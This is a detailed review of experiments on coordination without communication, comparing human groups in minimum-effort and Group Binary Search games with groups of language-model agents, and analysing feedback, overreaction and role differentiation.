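*Coordination and information*, an experiment Berninghaus and Ehrhart published in 2001, found that players' choices depended crucially on what they were told about the choices of others. Deck and Nikiforakis count four earlier tests, of which this experiment and one by Brandts and Cooper had favorable results. A 2005 study by Giovanna Devetag found no benefit, and neither did the sessions of the original 1990 experiment in which van Huyck and colleagues showed players the full distribution of choices.

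Economists disagree about whether full information helped in the 1990 sessions. Feri and colleagues cite them as showing higher effort with full information, whereas Devetag and Ortmann treat them as an exception to the generally favorable evidence. In the large 1990 groups, seeing that most choices were at or near 1 would have given the few remaining high choosers little reason to continue. Devetag and Ortmann conclude that full feedback seems to help mainly in small groups. This fits the fact that the minimum rises only when everyone choosing it moves up, which is easier when fewer people have to move. But the experiments differ in too many other ways to show that group size is the cause.

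Engelmann and Normann also found no significant difference between the two kinds of feedback in their Copenhagen experiment. Many of their groups reached the highest effort anyway, so extra information could not help as much. Full feedback may therefore make little difference when nearly everyone is giving up on high effort or nearly everyone already expects it.

### Games that can tolerate a laggard

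A median game could test whether full feedback matters only because one person can hold back the group. The 1991 median experiments cannot settle this, because players received little information beyond the group's result. According to Devetag and Ortmann, several later teams repeated the experiment with the same feedback.

Critical-mass games provide a closer test. In these games, a group succeeds when enough members take a risky option, and the required number can be less than the whole group. Devetag's 2003 experiment found that full feedback improved coordination in such a game, but her 2005 experiment with a minimum-effort game found no benefit.

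In *Overcoming Coordination Failure in a Critical Mass Game*, Masiliūnas (2017) let players decide how much their group would see. The experiment put 72 students in Maastricht into twelve groups of six. A safe option always paid 60 points, while a risky one paid 100 if enough players chose it and 5 if too few did. Success required all six players for the first 13 rounds, five for the next 15, and all six again for the last five. After choosing, players could pay to show their choice to the rest of the group. This cost one point more than keeping the choice private in half of the groups and 79 points more in the other half.

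All twelve groups settled on the safe option when success required all six players to choose the risky one. When the requirement fell to five, similar numbers of players tried the risky option whether disclosure was cheap (18 of 36) or expensive (15 of 36). Three of the six groups with cheap disclosure then reached the efficient equilibrium and stayed there when the requirement rose again, compared with none of the six groups with expensive disclosure.

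In four groups, four players chose the risky option in the first round with the lower requirement, one short of the number needed. In two of these groups disclosure was cheap, all four players showed their choices, and the group went on to succeed. In the other two it was expensive, only two or three players showed their choices, and the group returned to the safe option. Since all four groups started equally well, the difference probably came from what their members could see.

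The sample is small. If the cost of disclosure made no difference, all three successes would still fall in the cheap condition by chance one time in eleven. Comparing how many players chose the risky option at the end of that block gives stronger evidence of an effect (p = 0.02).

Cheap disclosure also differs from full feedback. Players disclosed risky choices far more often than safe ones, so the group saw mostly encouraging choices. Under full feedback, the group would have seen every safe choice too.

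Seeing others' choices can also undermine a good outcome. Masiliūnas describes an experiment by Garratt and Keister in which players could leave money in a bank or withdraw it. Bank runs were more common when players had three opportunities to withdraw and could see earlier withdrawals. Because the information and the number of opportunities changed together, the experiment does not separate their effects. But the players started from successful coordination, so most of the news they could receive was bad.

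### Watching choices in real time

Deck and Nikiforakis tested a stronger form of visibility with 30 groups of six students, using the payoffs in the first table of this report. Each of the ten rounds lasted 60 seconds. Every player began the round at effort 1 and could raise or lower it as often as they liked, but only the final choice counted for payment. Depending on the condition, players saw nobody else's effort during the round, the efforts of their two neighbours in a circle, or the efforts of all five others. Everyone received full feedback after the round.

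| View during the round | Groups reaching top effort | Average minimum | Efficiency | Wasted effort in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 of 10 | 2.8 | 45% | 15.9 |
| Two neighbours | 4 of 10 | 3.2 | 53% | 10.4 |
| All five others | 8 of 10 | 4.6 | 71% | 5.1 |

Efficiency is how far players' average earnings rose above the worst possible average, as a share of the gap between the worst and best possible averages. Wasted effort is the total effort that group members put in above the group's minimum.

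Ten groups could see nobody during the round but got full feedback after it. Five rose gradually to the top, and four quickly fell to the lowest effort or close to it. We would expect this split if full feedback encourages groups that start well and discourages those that start badly. But the experiment cannot confirm that explanation because it had no groups that saw only the minimum.

The average minimum was clearly higher when players could see all five others than when they could see none (p = 0.017). The number of successful groups is weaker evidence, because even if the view made no difference, at least eight of the thirteen successes would occur among groups with the full view about 17% of the time.

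One group shows how the real-time view could help. In the first round, five players reached effort 7 within 11 seconds. The sixth was still at 1 after 20 seconds, and many of the others lowered their effort again. The same happened in rounds 2 and 3. In round 4 the sixth player chose 7 after ten seconds, and the group stayed there for the rest of the game. During the minute, the five could show they were willing to choose 7, then lower their effort before it cost them anything. In an ordinary game, each attempt would have cost them a round's earnings.

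### Last-second panics

Letting players see their two neighbours' choices reduced wasted effort but did not significantly raise the minimum effort or earnings. Deck and Nikiforakis had expected it to help because each player's choice could reveal something about the choices of others around the circle. If a player's neighbour chooses 7, that neighbour's other neighbour may also be choosing 7.

A player could see the choices of only two of the five others and had to guess about the remaining three. A neighbour might choose 7 because everyone further along had chosen 7, or because someone further along had chosen a low number and the neighbour was trying to encourage them. Deck and Nikiforakis call this doubt about how to interpret what one sees "information uncertainty".

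The doubt was most damaging in the last few seconds of a round. In one group, all six players had coordinated on high effort in round 4 when, with three seconds left, one of them cut back. That player's two neighbours saw this and cut their effort, and then the players next to them reacted too. By the end of the round, four players had cut their effort from 7 to 1 and a fifth was on the way down. The sixth, on the opposite side of the circle, had no time to react. The group came close to the top again in rounds 5 and 9, and similar panics followed.

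Each player's reaction was reasonable, because staying at 7 is the better choice only if the chance that nobody else will drop to 1 is above the 40% threshold. A player who has just seen a neighbour drop has good reason to drop too, and doing so gives the next player reason to follow. As the deadline approaches, there is less time to restore confidence. Deck and Nikiforakis compare this with a bank run, in which people's fears about what others fear can ruin a stable situation.

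At first, players who could see everyone also cut their effort near the deadline. In rounds 1 to 5, average effort fell over the last ten seconds in every group, whichever view its members had. In rounds 6 to 10, it still fell in eight of the ten groups whose members saw only their neighbours, but in just two of the ten whose members saw everyone. Once all six players can see that all six are at 7, a high choice is no longer ambiguous. Two groups that saw everyone still failed, apparently because one player in each kept cutting effort shortly before the end of the round.

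### Faster play and more frequent signals

Leng, Friesen and colleagues (2017), in *A minimum effort coordination game experiment in continuous time*, also let players change their effort during 60-second rounds, but found a weaker benefit. They compared minimum-only with full information in both this fast version and ordinary rounds. Full information raised average effort only in the fast version, and higher average effort lowers players' earnings unless the minimum rises too. The minimum was also substantially higher with full information in the fast version, but the difference was not statistically significant.

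The method of payment may explain part of the contrast with the previous experiment. Deck and Nikiforakis paid only for the final choice, so players lost nothing by trying a high effort early in the minute. In the experiment by Leng and colleagues, earnings built up throughout the minute, and players gave up some of them for every moment they spent above the group's minimum.

Speed alone did not significantly improve coordination over ordinary rounds either. Players in the fast version could revise their effort every 0.3 seconds, or about 200 times a round, but those who saw only the minimum rarely managed to move up together during a round. Gärtner and colleagues note that most substantial changes came at the start of each minute, so in practice the game had about ten good opportunities to coordinate instead of thousands.

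This also bears on the 1998 experiment in which groups did better with more rounds. Rounds lasted 90 seconds in the game with the fewest rounds, 30 seconds in the middle one and 10 seconds in the one with the most, so every game took about 15 minutes. Players with the most rounds therefore received feedback nine times as often as those with the fewest. The later Copenhagen study kept the length of a round the same, so it did not test the pace of feedback. The results of Leng and colleagues suggest that faster feedback alone is unlikely to produce good coordination, at least when players learn only the group's minimum each time.

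### How much the first premise can support

These experiments support a narrower premise than the original argument's. In small, stable groups where several members are already willing to choose high effort, full feedback often helps those members persist until the others catch up. The effect is large enough to matter in some experiments, but too unreliable to predict whether a particular group will succeed.

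The clearest improvement from a real-time view came when players could show high effort at no cost and change their minds before payment. AI agents that submit one final choice per round cannot do this, so the results of after-round feedback are a better guide to their behavior. The neighbour experiment also suggests that additional information may not help, since players who see more may still be unable to tell what it means for the group.

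The benefit also depends on players choosing different effort levels. Full feedback helped leaders by showing them that others were trying too, and it could help laggards by showing them that others were waiting. If every agent chooses the same low effort, full feedback gives them no example of higher effort to follow. Even when agents' choices differ, those choosing high effort must persist when they see others doing the same, and those choosing low effort must move up to join them, much as people do.

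## Matching one another versus adding up to a target

The game in which Maini and colleagues compared people with language models poses a different problem from the one human groups faced in the minimum-effort experiments. This conflicts with the second premise, that groups of AI agents that cannot communicate face the same problem as those human groups. The game resembles a potluck dinner, where guests decide separately how much food to bring and hope to feed everyone without many leftovers. A guest who brings extra makes up for one who forgets, whereas a fast fuel crew in the airplane example cannot make up for slow cleaners.

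The potluck example comes from *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation*, by the psychologists Roberts and Goldstone (2011), who designed the game and tested it on students.

### The rules of Group Binary Search

In Group Binary Search, a computer picks a hidden whole number from 51 to 100. Each player privately enters a number from 0 to 50, and the group succeeds if the numbers add up to the target. Otherwise everyone receives the same feedback and tries again, for up to 15 rounds. With directional feedback, players learn only whether the total was too high or too low. With numerical feedback, they also learn by how much. Both types are aggregate feedback because players never see one another's numbers. They don't see the total or the target either.

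Every combination that adds up to the target is an equilibrium, and all are equally good. If the target is 75, two players can reach it in 26 ways, three players in 1,951 ways and ten players in more than 360 billion. The minimum-effort game has only seven equilibria, and one is better for everyone than the rest.

| | Minimum-effort game | Group Binary Search |
|---|---|---|
| Best outcome | Known: everyone chooses 7 | Hidden: a total from 51 to 100 |
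| Cost of a high number | Rises with each step | None |
| Secure choice | Effort 1 | None |
| One player goes too low | Nobody can make up for it | Others can make up for it |
| Choices that succeed | All the same | Any that add up |
| What richer feedback adds | What each player chose | The size of the error |

Economists drew a similar distinction long before either experiment. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, noted that theories of shared goods usually added up each community member's contribution, but that in some cases the smallest contribution decides the result. In a later note, Hirshleifer expressed the two rules as weights on contributions. Adding up gives every contribution a weight of one, whereas the weakest-link rule gives the smallest a weight of one and all the others zero. Group Binary Search also adds up contributions, but a total above the target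 fails just as a total below it does.

### Ignorance of the error and ignorance of other people

A player alone in the target game would be searching for a number from 51 to 100. With only directional feedback, they could halve the remaining range each round and would need just under five rounds on average. With numerical feedback, they would need at most two, because after one guess they could correct the error exactly. Numerical feedback is therefore useful even without other players. A player alone in the minimum-effort game would simply choose 7, so full feedback helps in that game only because players are unsure about one another.

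When other players join the search, each player can still work out from numerical feedback what they should have entered. A player who entered 10 and learns that the total was 20 too low knows that 30 would have been right, given everyone else's numbers. The other players can make the same calculation about their own numbers, and if they all try to correct the whole error, the total will be far too high. Players therefore still face strategic uncertainty, here about how strongly the others will react.

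### When corrections shrink the error

Let T be the target, S the group's total and e = S − T the error. Suppose each of n players corrects a fraction g of the last error by changing their own number by −g · e. The total then changes by −ng · e, so

new error = e − ng · e = (1 − ng) · e.

Each round multiplies the error by 1 − ng. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so ng must lie between 0 and 2. The group's reaction slope is −ng, and a slope of −1 corrects the error exactly in one round.

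For ten players who start 20 below the target, ignoring rounding, the error develops like this:

| Fraction each player corrects | ng | Error in successive rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | −20, −10, −5, −2.5 |
| 0.10 | 1 | −20, 0 |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | −20, +10, −5, +2.5 |
| 0.20 | 2 | −20, +20, −20, +20 |
| 0.30 | 3 | −20, +40, −80, +160 |

Suppose ten players have a target total of 70 and each starts at 5, so they are 20 short. If every player adds 20, the total rises to 250, which is 180 too high. Each then tries to subtract 180 but can go no lower than 0, so the total drops to 0. They are now 70 short, and everyone jumps to the maximum of 50, for a total of 500. The group then keeps swinging between 0 and 500, even though the correction each player tries to make would be right if nobody else moved.

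A similar problem arises in Cournot's model of competing firms, in which each firm chooses how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose each firm always picks the output that would have been best against its rivals' last choices. According to *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies* (2024), Palander found that the outputs of three such firms would swing back and forth forever and that those of more than three would also fail to settle. Fisher later stressed the importance of how fast the firms adjust, which corresponds to g here.

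People don't necessarily behave this way. The theory predicts ever larger swings with four firms, but Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2002) found no sign of them in the four-firm experiment reported in *Stability of the Cournot process*. The formula shows what would happen if players followed a fixed rule, so experiments are needed to find out what rule they follow.

### Why some players should stay put

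The obvious rule is for each player to correct an equal share of the error, so that g = 1/n. But players can enter only whole numbers, and if ten players are 17 short, each would have to add 1.7. Roberts and Goldstone describe a workaround in which each player adds 1, then adds another 1 with probability 0.7. The group adds 17 on average but has only about a 27% chance of adding exactly 17.

Hitting the target exactly is hard even when the group is close. If ten players are 1 short, exactly one of them has to add 1. If each does so with probability 1/10, there is only a 39% chance that exactly one will. The group would always succeed if the same player made the last correction every time and the other nine stayed put.

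The total is also more predictable when fewer players change their numbers. Suppose each player's change varies randomly around what it should be, with a standard deviation of 3, independently of the others. The standard deviation of the total is then 3 times the square root of the number of players who move, which is about 4 for a pair and 12 for a group of seventeen. If thirteen of the seventeen keep their numbers fixed, the standard deviation falls to 6.

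However, the four players who still move must react strongly enough to correct the error. If only m players react, each round multiplies the error by 1 − mg. If everyone waits for someone else to react, m is zero and the error does not shrink. Without communication, players must infer from the feedback alone how much the others are reacting.

### How groups of students performed

Roberts and Goldstone divided 106 students at Indiana University into 18 groups of 2 to 17. Each group played ten games, alternating between directional and numerical feedback. The students sat in the same room and could see how many others were playing, but could not talk. They received course credit rather than money, and could leave sooner if they solved the games quickly.

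Maini and colleagues went back to these data and recomputed the average number of rounds, counting each unsolved game as 15:

| Group size | Groups | Rounds, numerical | Rounds, directional | Solved, numerical | Solved, directional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 9 | 4.34 | 9.29 | 98% | 86% |
| 4–7 | 5 | 8.72 | 10.84 | 64% | 48% |
| 10–17 | 4 | 11.05 | 12.85 | 50% | 35% |

The 2011 paper prints lower directional means of 6.78, 9.78 and 11.95, which are almost certainly averages over both numerical and directional games. *Adaptive Group Coordination* (Roberts and Goldstone, 2009), an earlier conference paper on the same groups, reported that large groups took 11.05 rounds with numerical feedback, 12.85 with directional feedback and 11.95 overall. The text of the 2011 paper also gives 10.51 as the average for all directional games. The recomputed means average exactly 10.51 when weighted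 by the number of groups of each size, while the printed means average 8.76. The error makes the benefit of numerical feedback look half as large as it was.

For groups of 4 to 7, both recomputed means are about 0.9 rounds lower than the study's success rates and solving times imply. The difference is the same for both kinds of feedback, so the gap between the two means does not change.

Numerical feedback saved about five rounds in the smallest groups but only about two in the others. The 15-round limit may hide part of the benefit in large groups, which failed to solve many of their games. But we would also expect a smaller benefit if knowing the error is less useful when many people might correct it. The totals of large groups swung more widely, although Roberts and Goldstone had thought that individual mistakes might cancel out in these groups.

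Groups of every size improved with practice. On average, they needed 0.91 fewer rounds from one directional-feedback game to the next, and 0.57 fewer from one numerical-feedback game to the next.

One earlier experiment found the opposite effect of feedback. In 1952 Alex Bavelas described a similar game for groups of five, in which players knew what their numbers should add up to. Groups did worse when they learned the size of the error than when they learned only that they were wrong. Roberts and Goldstone doubt that this result would replicate, and it is unclear whether Bavelas tested more than a few groups. The effect could still be real, because if all five players correct for the whole error, the new error is four times as large and in the opposite direction. They can make that mistake only if they know the size of the error.

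### How people adjusted

Few players used the equal-share rule. In rounds where the error could be divided evenly among the players, Roberts and Goldstone found that about 15% of players in small groups corrected exactly their share, and nobody in the large groups did. An equal share is the right correction only if a player expects everyone else to make it too.

Even so, groups reacted with roughly the right strength on average. Maini and colleagues estimated reaction slopes of −0.59 for small groups, −1.05 for medium groups and −0.66 for large groups, all well within the stable range. A slope of −1.05 would turn an error of 40 into an error of 2 in the opposite direction after one round, yet medium groups took almost nine rounds to finish. Groups did far too much in some rounds and too little in others, which the average doesn't show. A group therefore needs steady reactions as well as the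 right average strength.

Players also made smaller changes as they approached the solution. They cut their adjustments by an average of 1.55 when the feedback changed direction, but by only 0.11 when it stayed the same. This makes sense even when players do not know the size of the error. If the total goes from too low to too high, the group's last change was larger than the error, so the next one should be smaller. Players have no such reason to make smaller changes when the feedback stays the same.

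To test this explanation, Roberts and Goldstone simulated groups of simple agents playing with directional feedback. All the agents moved in the direction the feedback called for, but they chose the size of their steps differently:

| Rule for the size of each step | Average rounds |
|---|---|
| A new random size every round | 13.63 |
| A new random size every round, tending to shrink over time | 12.84 |
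| Each agent keeps its own size, which tends to shrink over time | 12.00 |
| Each agent keeps its own size, which shrinks only when the feedback changes direction | 10.29 |
| Human groups | 10.51 |

Agents that waited for a change of direction before taking smaller steps were significantly faster than all the others, and their average was statistically indistinguishable from that of the human groups. They kept taking large steps while the target was far away and slowed down only after passing it. Agents that reduced their steps based only on elapsed time either slowed down too early or kept swinging around the target. A matching average does not prove that people follow this rule, but the rule also fits how the students changed their reactions.

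### How members took on different roles

In large groups, each player's reactions became more consistent from round to round. Differences between players tended to grow over the ten games, and large groups solved games faster when their members differed more in how strongly they reacted. In small groups, members became more alike, and differences between them did not predict how fast they solved games.

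Maini and colleagues found that the share of players who kept the same number throughout a numerical game rose with group size, from 4% in small groups to 12% in medium groups and 19% in large ones. Short games cannot explain this pattern, because small groups had the shortest games and so the fewest chances to change.

Many members of large groups said they had stopped reacting near the target because they assumed someone else would make the last correction. In every large group, at least one person expected the rest to overreact and deliberately moved the wrong way to compensate. Roberts and Goldstone calculated that the groups would have finished sooner without these moves.

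The evidence that different roles make large groups faster is suggestive but weak. It comes from only four groups, and the reported significance levels match those obtained by treating their 40 games as independent. Practice could also explain the result, since large groups became both faster and more varied as they played.

In *The Emergence of Specialized Roles Within Groups*, Goldstone, Andrade-Lotero and colleagues (2024) draw on this game and two others to suggest a broader explanation: roles emerge when each member adjusts their behavior to complement what they expect the others to do. If so, a player who keeps the same number is contributing when the others can rely on it. Measuring effort by how often each player changed their number would wrongly classify that player as a free rider.

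### Whether AI agents face the same problem

Coordination without communication is at least two problems, though the second premise treats it as one. If five agents each write one part of a program that works only when every part works, their task resembles the minimum-effort game. If they instead draw on a shared budget that they should use up but not exceed, their task resembles Group Binary Search. Human experiments can help predict what the agents will do only if the people faced the same kind of task.

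Choosing the same number as one another helps agents in the minimum-effort game but can hurt them in Group Binary Search. Ten agents that always match never waste effort in the minimum-effort game and only have to settle on a high number. In Group Binary Search, their total is always a multiple of ten, so they can reach only five of the fifty possible targets. Christoph Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, notes that identical strategies also make the total swing back and forth.

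Results on feedback do not transfer automatically between the two kinds of game either. If a group gains nothing from numerical feedback when its choices must add up to a target, the agents may be bad at dividing a correction among themselves, but they might still benefit from full feedback in a minimum-effort game. Agents that use numerical feedback well to reach a target may never have had to risk relying on one another.

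In both games, human groups often benefit when some members keep their numbers unchanged after a failed round. In the minimum-effort game, these members are leaders who keep choosing high effort even though it lowers their own earnings, whereas keeping the same number in Group Binary Search carries no penalty. Agents that change their numbers after almost every failure could therefore do badly in either game, and experimenters can check for this by measuring how often agents switch.

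## How language-model groups react to feedback about the total

The third premise of the original argument is that AI agents use feedback much as people do. Maini and colleagues tested it by having language models replay the games of Group Binary Search that the Indiana students had played. They concluded that knowing the size of the error helps people substantially but has only small effects on language models. That small average effect combines some models that did better with numerical feedback and others that did much worse.

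### Replaying the students' games

The replay copied the 18 student sessions game by game, with the same group sizes, hidden targets, kinds of feedback and 15-round limit. In most groups, every player ran on the same model. The models were DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Each agent's prompt included the rules, the range of possible targets and the names of the other players. It also included a statement that each player decides whether and how to adjust, so agents knew they could keep the same number. In every round, the harness added the agent's earlier numbers and the group's feedback since the first game.

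In one version of the prompt, the agent answered immediately with a number. In the other, it reasoned step by step first, but the harness kept only the number. An agent that had decided to keep its number the same while others adjusted theirs would therefore have had to reach that decision again in the next round. DeepSeek-V3.1 played only the step-by-step version.

### What knowing the size of the error was worth

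The table shows how many fewer rounds groups needed with numerical feedback than with directional feedback. A negative number means they needed more rounds. As before, an unsolved game counts as 15 rounds.

| Players | 2–3 per group | 4–7 per group | 10–17 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 5.0 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3, direct answer | −0.9 | 2.3 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, direct answer | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
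| Llama 3.3, direct answer | −2.3 | −3.9 | −2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, step by step | 1.4 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, step by step | 1.6 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, step by step | −0.9 | −2.1 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.3, step by step | −3.1 | −4.6 | −0.7 |

The effect looks small on average across the seven model rows (−0.4, −1.0 and −0.2), but Llama 3.3 did worse with numerical feedback at every group size. When its agents answered directly in medium groups, they solved 13 of 25 games with directional feedback and none with numerical feedback. The effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash depended on the prompt.

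DeepSeek-V3.1 did better with numerical feedback at every group size, and in medium and large groups its success rate rose by the same amount as the students'. In medium groups, the model went from solving 14 of 25 games to solving 18, and the students went from 12 to 16. In large groups, the model went from 6 of 20 to 9, and the students went from 7 to 10.

In small groups, numerical feedback saved the students three times as many rounds as it saved DeepSeek-V3.1, mostly because the students were slower without the numbers. The students needed 9.3 rounds with directional feedback and 4.3 with numerical feedback, while DeepSeek-V3.1 needed 6.7 and 5.0. Every model was faster than the students in small groups with directional feedback. In medium groups, DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step, solved all 25 of its directional games, about twice as many as the students. A group that gains less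 from richer feedback therefore does not necessarily coordinate badly.

Each condition had only five medium and four large groups, so a gain of two rounds is hard to distinguish from chance, even for the students. The clearest differences are the students' large gain in small groups and Llama 3.3's worse results with feedback.

### How much overreaction explains

Maini and colleagues attribute the models' difficulties partly to overreaction. The average reaction slope was −0.77 for students and −1.39 for models, and the models' slopes were steeper than the students' in 19 of 21 comparisons. By the rule from the previous section, each round multiplies the error by one plus the slope. An error of 40 would then shrink like this:

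| | Start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students (−0.77) | 40 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Models (−1.39) | 40 | −15 | 6 | −2 |

The models overshoot and the students undershoot, but both errors shrink quickly. Overreacting by this much on average might delay a group by a round or two, which is not enough to explain why so many groups were still wrong after 15 rounds.

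Some models had much steeper slopes than the average. With step-by-step reasoning, slopes ranged from −1.5 to −1.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from −1.6 to −1.9 for Llama 3.3. At a slope of −1.9, an error of 40 would still be about 9 after 14 corrections, so overreaction alone could explain many of the failures in these groups.

However, a slope fitted to a group's record is a rough guide to how well the group corrects its errors. Suppose a group's total keeps swinging between 20 too low and 60 too high. It rises by 80 after every low round and falls by 80 after every high one, so the fitted slope is −2. The slope cannot stay steeper than that for long, because nobody can enter less than 0 or more than 50. We would therefore expect a slope near −2 from a group that spends most of the game swinging back and forth.

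A slope near −1 is also ambiguous. Perfect correction produces one, but so does a total that varies randomly around the target, because a high total will usually be followed by a lower one.

The results for large groups with numerical feedback show how little the slope reveals about success:

| Large groups, numerical feedback | Reaction slope | Games solved | Average final error in unsolved games |
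|---|---|---|---|
| Students | −0.66 | 50% | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V3, direct answer | −0.52 | 5% | 9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, direct answer | −1.79 | 30% | 52 |
| Llama 3.3, direct answer | −1.56 | 0% | 56 |
| DeepSeek-V3, step by step | −1.69 | 30% | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, step by step | −1.46 | 45% | 10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, step by step | −1.80 | 0% | 147 |
| Llama 3.3, step by step | −1.63 | 5% | 129 |

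DeepSeek-V3 had the mildest slope when it answered directly, even milder than the students', but solved one of 20 games. When it reasoned first, it overreacted much more but solved six.

With numerical feedback, groups of Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash agents often ended far from the target, especially when they used step-by-step reasoning. With directional feedback, their large groups missed by much less, 12 for Llama 3.3 and 23 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Numerical feedback probably made the total swing more widely. An agent that learns the total is 60 too low may add most of the 60 itself, and the sixteen other agents may do the same. Agents that know only that the total is too low have less reason to make such a large change.

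### Why groups near the target kept missing

The DeepSeek groups usually came close to the target but did not reach it. In large groups, unsolved games ended 7 to 10 away from the target on average. If all the members of a group of 16 change their numbers by one in the same direction, the total moves by 16, so the groups were often too close to the target to reach it by all moving together.

The same thing can happen with two players. If they are 1 short and each adds 1, they are then 1 too high. If each then subtracts 1, they are 1 short again, and this can repeat until the game ends. DeepSeek-V3 seems to have had this problem when it answered directly. Its small groups failed 13 of 44 games with numerical feedback, and those games ended only 1.2 away from the target on average. With directional feedback, where the players could not tell that they were only 1 away, the same groups failed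 3 games.

To get out of this loop, one player has to keep the same number while the others adjust. Students often did this near the target, and some kept the same number for a whole game, which no model agent did. Nearly all the agents changed their numbers at the start of a game, and in most conditions they kept switching often until the end. Maini and colleagues call this an action bias and suggest that the models may associate changing an answer with making progress.

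Constant switching also makes the total noisier. In the earlier example of seventeen players, the total varied about half as much when thirteen of them kept the same choice. If the total is right on average, this raises the chance of hitting the target exactly from about 3% to nearly 7% per round, and the chance of hitting it at least once in 14 rounds from 37% to 62%. The average reaction is the same in both cases, so the reaction slope would not show the difference.

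### Learning from one game to the next

Student groups got faster with practice under both kinds of feedback, but none of the models clearly did. With directional feedback, the models' average change per game ranged from 0.39 fewer rounds to 0.31 more, and all of these changes could have been due to chance. With numerical feedback, most models also stayed about the same, but Gemini 2.0 Flash got slower when it reasoned step by step, needing 0.89 more rounds with each successive game.

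The 15-round limit hides some of the changes. When Llama 3.3 answered directly, all its medium and large groups used all 15 rounds of every numerical game, so half of its sessions could show neither improvement nor decline. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved by 0.22 rounds per numerical game, compared with 0.57 for the students. With only 18 sessions each, the uncertainty ranges overlap considerably, so the evidence that DeepSeek-V3.1 and the students learned differently is weak.

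One of DeepSeek-V3.1's answers shows an agent failing to use its experience. At the start of its tenth game with a single partner, the agent listed its earlier opening numbers, all 25. It worked out that half of an average target would be about 38, then chose 25 again for consistency. If both players open with 25, their total is 50, which is lower than any possible target.

### Different models, temperatures and instructions

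Maini and colleagues also mixed DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash in the same groups, since groups might do better if their members were less alike. With directional feedback, the mixed groups did about as well as single-model groups. With numerical feedback they did much worse, solving 6 of 44 games in small groups and none of 45 in larger ones. Pairs of one Gemini and one Llama agent took 5.6 rounds with directional feedback and 13.7 with numerical feedback.

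Most of the mixed small groups' failures were near misses, ending 1.5 away from the target on average. Agents with different habits can still keep missing the target if they all try to correct the last small error. Variety helps only if it leads some members to keep their choices the same while others adjust.

A simpler way to make identical agents behave differently is to vary their temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Giving each member of a small group a different temperature had little effect on DeepSeek-V3 groups. With numerical feedback, it slowed Gemini 2.0 Flash groups from 7.2 to 9.9 rounds and Llama 3.3 groups from 11.3 to 12.7, though the results varied widely between groups.

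Telling the agents how to react did not work reliably either. In another test, the prompt gave agents the group's last total and asked them to develop a consistent and distinctive level of reaction, and to react less if the group seemed to be overcorrecting. Performance got worse in five of six comparisons. The exception was Llama 3.3 with numerical feedback, which improved from 11.3 to 10.0 rounds. Because the test changed the advice and the information together, it is unclear which one caused the slowdown. One weakness of the advice is that identical agents who are all told to react less may all do so.

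### Training agents to stay put

None of these tests shows whether constant switching causes failure or just accompanies it. To find out, Maini and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, to keep its number more often. They used a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers the same prompt many times (32 in this case) and training makes the answers that score better than the rest more likely.

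Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored the answers. An agent earned 1 point for keeping its number with a coherent reason, such as avoiding overcorrection, lost a quarter of a point for keeping it without one, and got nothing for changing it. The score did not depend on whether the group reached the target.

The agents almost never kept their numbers at the start of training and almost always did by the end. The groups tended to solve the most games, and solve them fastest, at intermediate stages.

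This pattern is easy to explain for a group that is nearly finished. Suppose five players are 1 short and each independently either adds 1 or stays put. They succeed only if exactly one of them moves:

| Chance that each player stays put | Chance that the group succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 80% | 41% |
| 100% | 0% |

The experiment is the best evidence that constant switching causes some of the failures, because the groups ran on the same model at different stages of training. The evidence is still limited, because each result rests on 15 games and training may have changed other behavior besides how often the agents switched, such as how far they moved each time.

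The large student groups also had an advantage over the trained groups because some students stayed put for the whole game. When every agent is equally likely to stay put, the number that move varies from round to round.

### Personas and thinking about others

Riedl tested whether prompts can lead agents to take on different roles. All the games used directional feedback, so they do not show what numerical feedback would add. The prompt omitted the number of players and the range of possible targets, and games could last longer than 15 rounds.

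In a first set of 7,150 games with GPT-4.1, each extra player lowered the odds of success by about 8%, so going from 3 players to 15 cut them by more than 60%. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds by about half, which would turn a 50% chance of success into 60%. Maini and colleagues found little effect of temperature, but they ran far fewer games and could easily have missed a difference of this size.

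The main experiment used groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents, with 200 groups for each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game. The persona prompt also gave each agent an invented name, occupation and personality. The third prompt added an instruction to think about what the other agents might guess and what roles they might be playing.

All three prompts also included an instruction to start by guessing the midpoint of the range still open. This works well for one player but poorly when ten players all do it. In Riedl's simulations, groups that followed the instruction exactly swung between too high and too low unless the target happened to be divisible by the number of players.

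For GPT-4.1, success did not differ significantly between the three prompts. The experiment was then repeated with four other models:

| Games solved | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Personas raised success by 15 percentage points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 20 points for Qwen3. With 100 groups per prompt, chance would rarely produce differences that large. In the GPT-4.1 games, the particular mix of personas in a group made no detectable difference. Adding the instruction to think about others improved on personas alone only with Llama 3.1 70B, and that two-point gain could easily be chance.

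Qwen3 agents often got stuck in endless reasoning. One typical agent had learned that 8 was too low and 9 was too high, and could not find a whole number in between. It did not consider that the other players might have changed their numbers. To get the agents to finish, Riedl added an instruction to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered it more than once. The Qwen3 results therefore come from agents that were given some encouragement to repeat their guesses.

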